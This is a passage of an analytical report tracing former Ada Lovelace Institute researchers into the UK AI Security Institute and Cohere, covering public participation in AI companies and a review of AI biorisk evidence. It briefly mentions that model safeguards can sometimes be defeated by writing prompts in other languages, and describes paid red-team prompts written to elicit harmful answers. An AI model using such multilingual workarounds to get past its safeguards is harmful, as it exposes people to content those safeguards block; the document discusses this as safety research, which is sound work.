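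The team introduced itself in July 2025 in the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*. It argued that the greatest risks from new technologies usually come from how people deploy them, a view Ada's researchers would recognise. Its four priorities were overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in the financial system. It also planned to map where people use advanced AI, including uses their employers haven't approved, and to study which groups are most vulnerable.

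This is much closer to *Safety first?* than AISI's tests of weapons knowledge are. But the post has no named author, and the view that risk depends on context was common among social scientists long before Ada existed. Strait's arrival may have strengthened the work, or AISI may have hired him because it had already decided to do this kind of work.

### The change of name and the missing powers

Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that when AISI took its present name in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that its work would not change. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The government also announced a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office.

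Ada publicly expressed disappointment. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, accepted that national security mattered but thought the government was abandoning a much wider set of problems, including inequality, jobs and the environment. He was "deeply concerned" that it had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope. *Under the radar?* had already reported that some of Ada's interviewees were optimistic about AISI but wanted the government to protect it from political shifts.

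Birtwistle seems to have been right about bias. No post listed on the AI Security Institute's blog since the change mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary. But he was too pessimistic about AISI's interest in society more generally. Apart from the resilience team's work, AISI has studied chatbots' effects on voters and, with the government's Future of Work Unit, whether AI makes workers more productive.

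AISI still has none of the legal powers Ada asked for. It can't demand a model or its training data, and it can't block a release. Voluntary access has worked better than Ada expected in 2024, at least with some companies. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States allowed to test it, though Anthropic could legally have refused.

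The government's approach to sector regulators partly matches what Ada wanted. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents a "context-based" approach, in which existing regulators respond to how people use AI in practice. Ada also wanted AISI to help test the products, and new powers for everyone involved. The collaboration with the Bank of England is the nearest example so far, but it monitors a trend and does not approve or reject products. The UK still lacks an effective system for reporting AI incidents, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, so the third kind of information in *Safe beyond sale* remains largely missing.

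### Advice and hiring in both directions

Strait's move to AISI was in a sense a move to DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, because AISI was part of DSIT when he joined. No other direct move from Ada to the department can be confirmed. Christopher Thomas comes closest, but he advised DSIT while working at the Alan Turing Institute.

In August 2026, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* described DSIT as "now scrapped" and reported that Henry de Zoete, who had helped set up AISI, was the institute's new director. UKTN doesn't identify the successor department, and it is unclear which minister AISI now answers to.

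In 2023 Ada agreed to advise DSIT's AI Regulation Policy Team as an outside organisation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Memorandum of Understanding* sets out the terms. The agreement ran for twelve months, with a possible extension of six, and was not legally binding. Ada would comment on a project, whose name is missing from the published text, and be available for "general consultation on wider AI policy". DSIT paid nothing. Ada would own any new intellectual property it created, but DSIT could use it for the project permanently and free of charge.

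The arrangement gave Ada a chance to be heard while it was campaigning for laws the government had not agreed to pass. Either side could end it with a month's notice, or less for a short project. There is no sign that it softened Ada's public criticism; *Safety first?* appeared the following year.

The government also contributed to Ada's research on evaluations. According to Ada's project page, *Evaluation of foundation models*, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport supported the work through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. The funder supplied the initial hypotheses and specified the outputs it wanted, though Ada stresses that the findings were independent. Stein and DSIT officials commented on drafts of *Under the radar?*, so people in government knew Ada's argument in detail before publication, and at least several months before Strait changed jobs.

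People have also moved from government to Ada. Gaia Marcus, who became Ada's director after Kind, had worked in government, as had Birtwistle and Nuala Polo, who works on UK policy at Ada. Former officials know what a department is already considering and how to write a recommendation that it might accept. If the government later does what Ada recommended, that may be because Ada correctly judged what was likely to happen.

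This makes Strait's own effect very hard to isolate. If AISI started testing AI products jointly with a health regulator, as *Safety first?* proposed, Strait might have argued for it in a meeting. An official might equally have read the post, remembered a conversation from the year of the memorandum, or had the same idea independently. Good evidence of Strait's influence would be minutes or a colleague's account showing that AISI had planned something else until he intervened, but AISI doesn't publish such records.

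## Aidan Peppin at Cohere, and ties with AI companies

Aidan Peppin is the only former Ada staff member known to have joined an AI company. He trained as a sociologist and worked at the Wellcome Trust before joining Ada. In 2020 MyData, a conference on personal data, introduced him as an Ada researcher who studied what people and communities think about technology. He was then working on the Citizens' Biometrics Council. Ada had planned for 60 members, but its report *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* gives the final number as 50. The council met in person and online between February and October 2020.

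Peppin later reviewed research on public attitudes to data and, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation, worked with the Alan Turing Institute on a UK-wide poll about AI. In the abstract of his May 2022 talk in Lancaster University's *DSI Wednesdays Lunch Time Talk* (2022), he argued that this mattered because AI affects people who have little say in how it works, and they stop trusting it if it harms them or disappoints their hopes. A company could accept that argument for purely commercial reasons.

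### Public participation in AI companies

While at Ada, Peppin helped to find out whether companies did accept it. *Going public* (2023), by Lara Groves, Peppin, Strait and Jenny Brennan, draws on interviews with 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three were outside experts. All four authors worked at Ada during the research. Groves led the interviews, with help from Peppin and Brennan.

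The interviewees liked the idea of public participation but had seen little of it. When Groves and colleagues asked what methods they had used, most listed methods they had heard of. The most common was consulting outsiders, usually specialists rather than members of the public, about a product's design. Product teams also tested products on small groups of likely users. One interviewee recalled members of the public discussing the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the exercise lacked focus and the company didn't find it useful.

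The obstacles included cost, the time participation takes, and the difficulty of measuring its benefits. Many practitioners had no background in social science or community work, and it was often unclear whose job participation was. Some interviewees had to justify fairness projects by explaining how they would increase revenue. Others worried about exploiting people from marginalised groups, and one remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Companies had little reason to publish what they learnt, since rivals might benefit and the publicity might be bad.

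General-purpose models made participation harder. A person can say whether they would want a particular product in their doctor's surgery, but it is hard to form a useful opinion about a model with thousands of possible uses. Most interviewees thought regulation could encourage participation, though one expected companies to look for ways around it. Two suggested borrowing from the US approval process for medical devices, which requires companies to involve patients.

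The sample was small, and some interviewees may have known of projects they couldn't discuss. But Groves and colleagues chose many of the interviewees for their interest in participation, so a random group of employees would probably have known of even less.

Groves and colleagues also sorted the methods using Sherry Arnstein's scale, which ranks forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. Citizens' juries and cooperatives came in the top group. Consultation, crowdsourcing and open-source release counted as tokenism, and surveys as non-participation. This ranking is harsh, and it would put Peppin's own poll in the bottom group. But it provides a clear test of whether participants can decide anything, and the companies failed that test.

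### Participation at Cohere

Peppin became policy and responsible AI lead at Cohere For AI, now Cohere Labs, sometime between January 2023 and December 2024. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes the lab as a non-profit affiliated with Cohere, a Canadian company, and focused on open science and multilingual research. The latest dated evidence of his job is *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (May 2025), which lists him under Cohere itself. That may mean a new post or just a different label, and it is unclear whether he still works there.

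The lab's best-known project, Aya, has much of what *Going public* found missing elsewhere. More than 3,000 people helped build its training data in 114 languages, according to *Kaleidoscope* (2025). *Aya Dataset* (2024) calls this participatory research. Anyone could attend the monthly meetings, and contributors could take on different roles. They were motivated by community, identity and social justice rather than money. *Aya Model* (2024), the companion paper, presents the project as an attempt to change who does research and where.

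Peppin probably didn't bring this approach from Ada. Aya took about a year and its first papers appeared in February 2024, so the project must have started around the time he was helping with the interviews for *Going public*. He may have influenced its later stages.

Aya also does poorly on the test in *Going public*. Its contributors mainly wrote and corrected training examples, which is a form of crowdsourcing, and the lab then released the results openly. Peppin and his co-authors had classed both crowdsourcing and open release as tokenism. Aya's contributors had more say than crowdworkers usually get, but only over a research project, and there is no sign that they could decide anything about the products Cohere sells.

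Peppin's own work at the lab has mostly been about language. In *Translating Safety*, Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) argued that developers train models to be safe mainly in English, which leaves speakers of other languages with weaker protection. This gap also creates a security problem for everyone, because an attacker can sometimes defeat a model's safeguards by writing in another language.

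To improve the data, the lab paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that might produce harmful answers. They also labelled each harm as "global" if people would recognise it anywhere, or "local" if it depended on a particular culture or history. Training on local harms made the models better at avoiding global ones too. The native speakers influenced the work, since an engineer who speaks only English could easily miss a local slur. But they worked from a list of harm categories and don't seem to have had a say in how Cohere used the results.

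*Translating Safety* makes five recommendations, which cover more languages, better reporting and annotators from different cultures. None would give the public a say in whether or how a company releases a model. *The AI Language Gap* (2024), an earlier Cohere Labs briefing credited to the whole team, mostly recommends that policymakers support multilingual research and datasets. Peppin's series on AI and technical governance is a conversation among experts from industry, government, universities and civil society.

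Peppin's focus therefore seems to have shifted from giving the public influence over technology to making technology useful to more people. Cohere doesn't appear to have published anything like the Citizens' Biometrics Council. He may have proposed a similar project and failed to get funding, or run one that the company kept private. Multilingual research is likely to remain the lab's priority because Marzieh Fadaee, who wrote *Translating Safety* with him, became head of the lab in September 2025, according to World Summit AI's *Multilingual AI's longitude problem*.

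### The Reality of AI and Biorisk

Peppin kept working with Ada's researchers after he left. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence that AI could help someone cause a biological disaster. Strait and Jones, both listed under Ada, were among the 13 authors. The paper also examined whether the evidence justified the attention governments and companies were giving this risk, and cited as an example the tests at AISI, which Strait joined within months.

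The authors considered two ways AI might increase the danger. A chatbot might help someone find information and plan an attack, or a specialised biological model might help an expert design something harmful. In each case they asked how much AI added to what people could already do with the internet and other existing tools.

They found four main studies of chatbots. In one, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The study concluded that the technology could make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but it hadn't compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search. RAND, a US research organisation, made that comparison with 45 participants and found that teams with a chatbot didn't produce significantly better plans. OpenAI got a similar result with 100 people. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but published few details. One contractor,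 Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies.

Even with a good plan, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skills. Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. The specialised models also needed expert users and scarce data, and they often performed worse than expected.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that biological harm from AI was a future risk rather than an immediate threat, but said dismissing it would be irresponsible. They wanted researchers to study every stage of an attack, run more rigorous experiments, and focus on models made for biology rather than all general-purpose models.

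This was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but that evidence was too thin to be very reassuring. A study of 45 people can easily miss a modest effect. The paper also quoted Carl Sagan's saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden of proof on people who see a danger. Someone who thinks a single engineered pandemic could kill millions might instead want developers to show that their models are safe.

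The best later experiment supports the paper's emphasis on practical skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. The trial was much closer to what Peppin and colleagues had asked for than a test of written plans, but it covered only novices and mid-2025 models.

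Developers, meanwhile, had become more cautious. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic announced that it had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological or similar weapon. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability. Both companies called these steps precautionary, and neither had proved that its model could help a novice make such a weapon. Still, both had stopped ruling it out within eight months of the paper, which made its description of a "future risk" look less accurate. Both systems were also general-purpose, and Peppin and colleagues had thought such systems deserved less attention than specialised tools.

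### Arguments for and against joining a company

People like Peppin have good reason to join companies, judging by the interviews in *Going public*. The companies lacked staff who knew how to work with the public, and often nobody was responsible for doing so. Someone who has helped to run a citizens' council could fill both gaps. An employee can also affect a model while colleagues are still building it. Peppin did more than comment on finished work, since he co-authored *Aya Expanse* (Dang et al., 2024), a paper on one of the lab's families of models.

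Industry experience is also useful to a research institute. Strait had worked at DeepMind, and the Ada Lovelace Institute says Brennan had been a data engineer at Twitter. Groves and colleagues found some of their interviewees through their own contacts in industry.

The main argument against such moves is that the employer has commercial interests and controls the employee's job. In its response to the White House's plans for AI, Cohere warned that overregulation could slow American companies and help China, and linked to a briefing from its research lab on the limits of thresholds. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* also criticises thresholds, specifically rules that single out models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

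Peppin's name isn't on the response, and he may not have worked on the briefing either. The criticism may also be right, since smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones. Strait, Jones and several academics, who have no obvious stake in Cohere, made the same criticism in the biorisk paper. But Cohere benefits when its research lab reaches this conclusion, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have published the opposite one as readily.

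Companies can also gain credit from responsible research without giving the researchers much power. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave Cohere a point for advancing safety research because it supports the lab's scholars programme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) was much less favourable about Cohere's risk management. It gave the company zero on two criteria, having a committee to advise management on risky decisions and having designated people to challenge them, because its published framework mentions neither. Cohere may have such people anyway. If it doesn't, a policy lead has to rely on persuasion, and one interviewee in *Going public* thought championing participation put a person at odds with the rest of the company.

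In June 2025 the UK government and Cohere signed a voluntary agreement to cooperate on AI. The agreement, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), suggests joint research with AISI on societal resilience, which is probably Strait's area. It doesn't name any individuals or mention Ada, and there is no evidence that Strait or Peppin was involved.

### Industry members of Ada's board

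Ada is also connected to companies through its Oversight Board, which leads the institute's strategic development and is responsible for its long-term sustainability. The Centre for Technomoral Futures' undated *Professor Shannon Vallor appointed to Oversight Board of the Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that the Nuffield Foundation appointed Shakir Mohamed, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Ali Shah, who leads work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture. They joined five existing members, along with Vallor, a professor who directs the centre.

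Groves and colleagues wrote that Ada accepts no funding from technology companies, but Mohamed, who works for one of the companies it studies, helps to set its direction. He can tell Ada how a large AI lab works, but Ada might also become more reluctant to criticise his employer. It hasn't obviously done so, and its 2025 strategy objected strongly to the concentration of market power. Mohamed's ideas had in any case reached Ada's researchers through his published work. *Going public* cites a paper by Mohamed and his co-authors to explain its "sociotechnical" view of AI.
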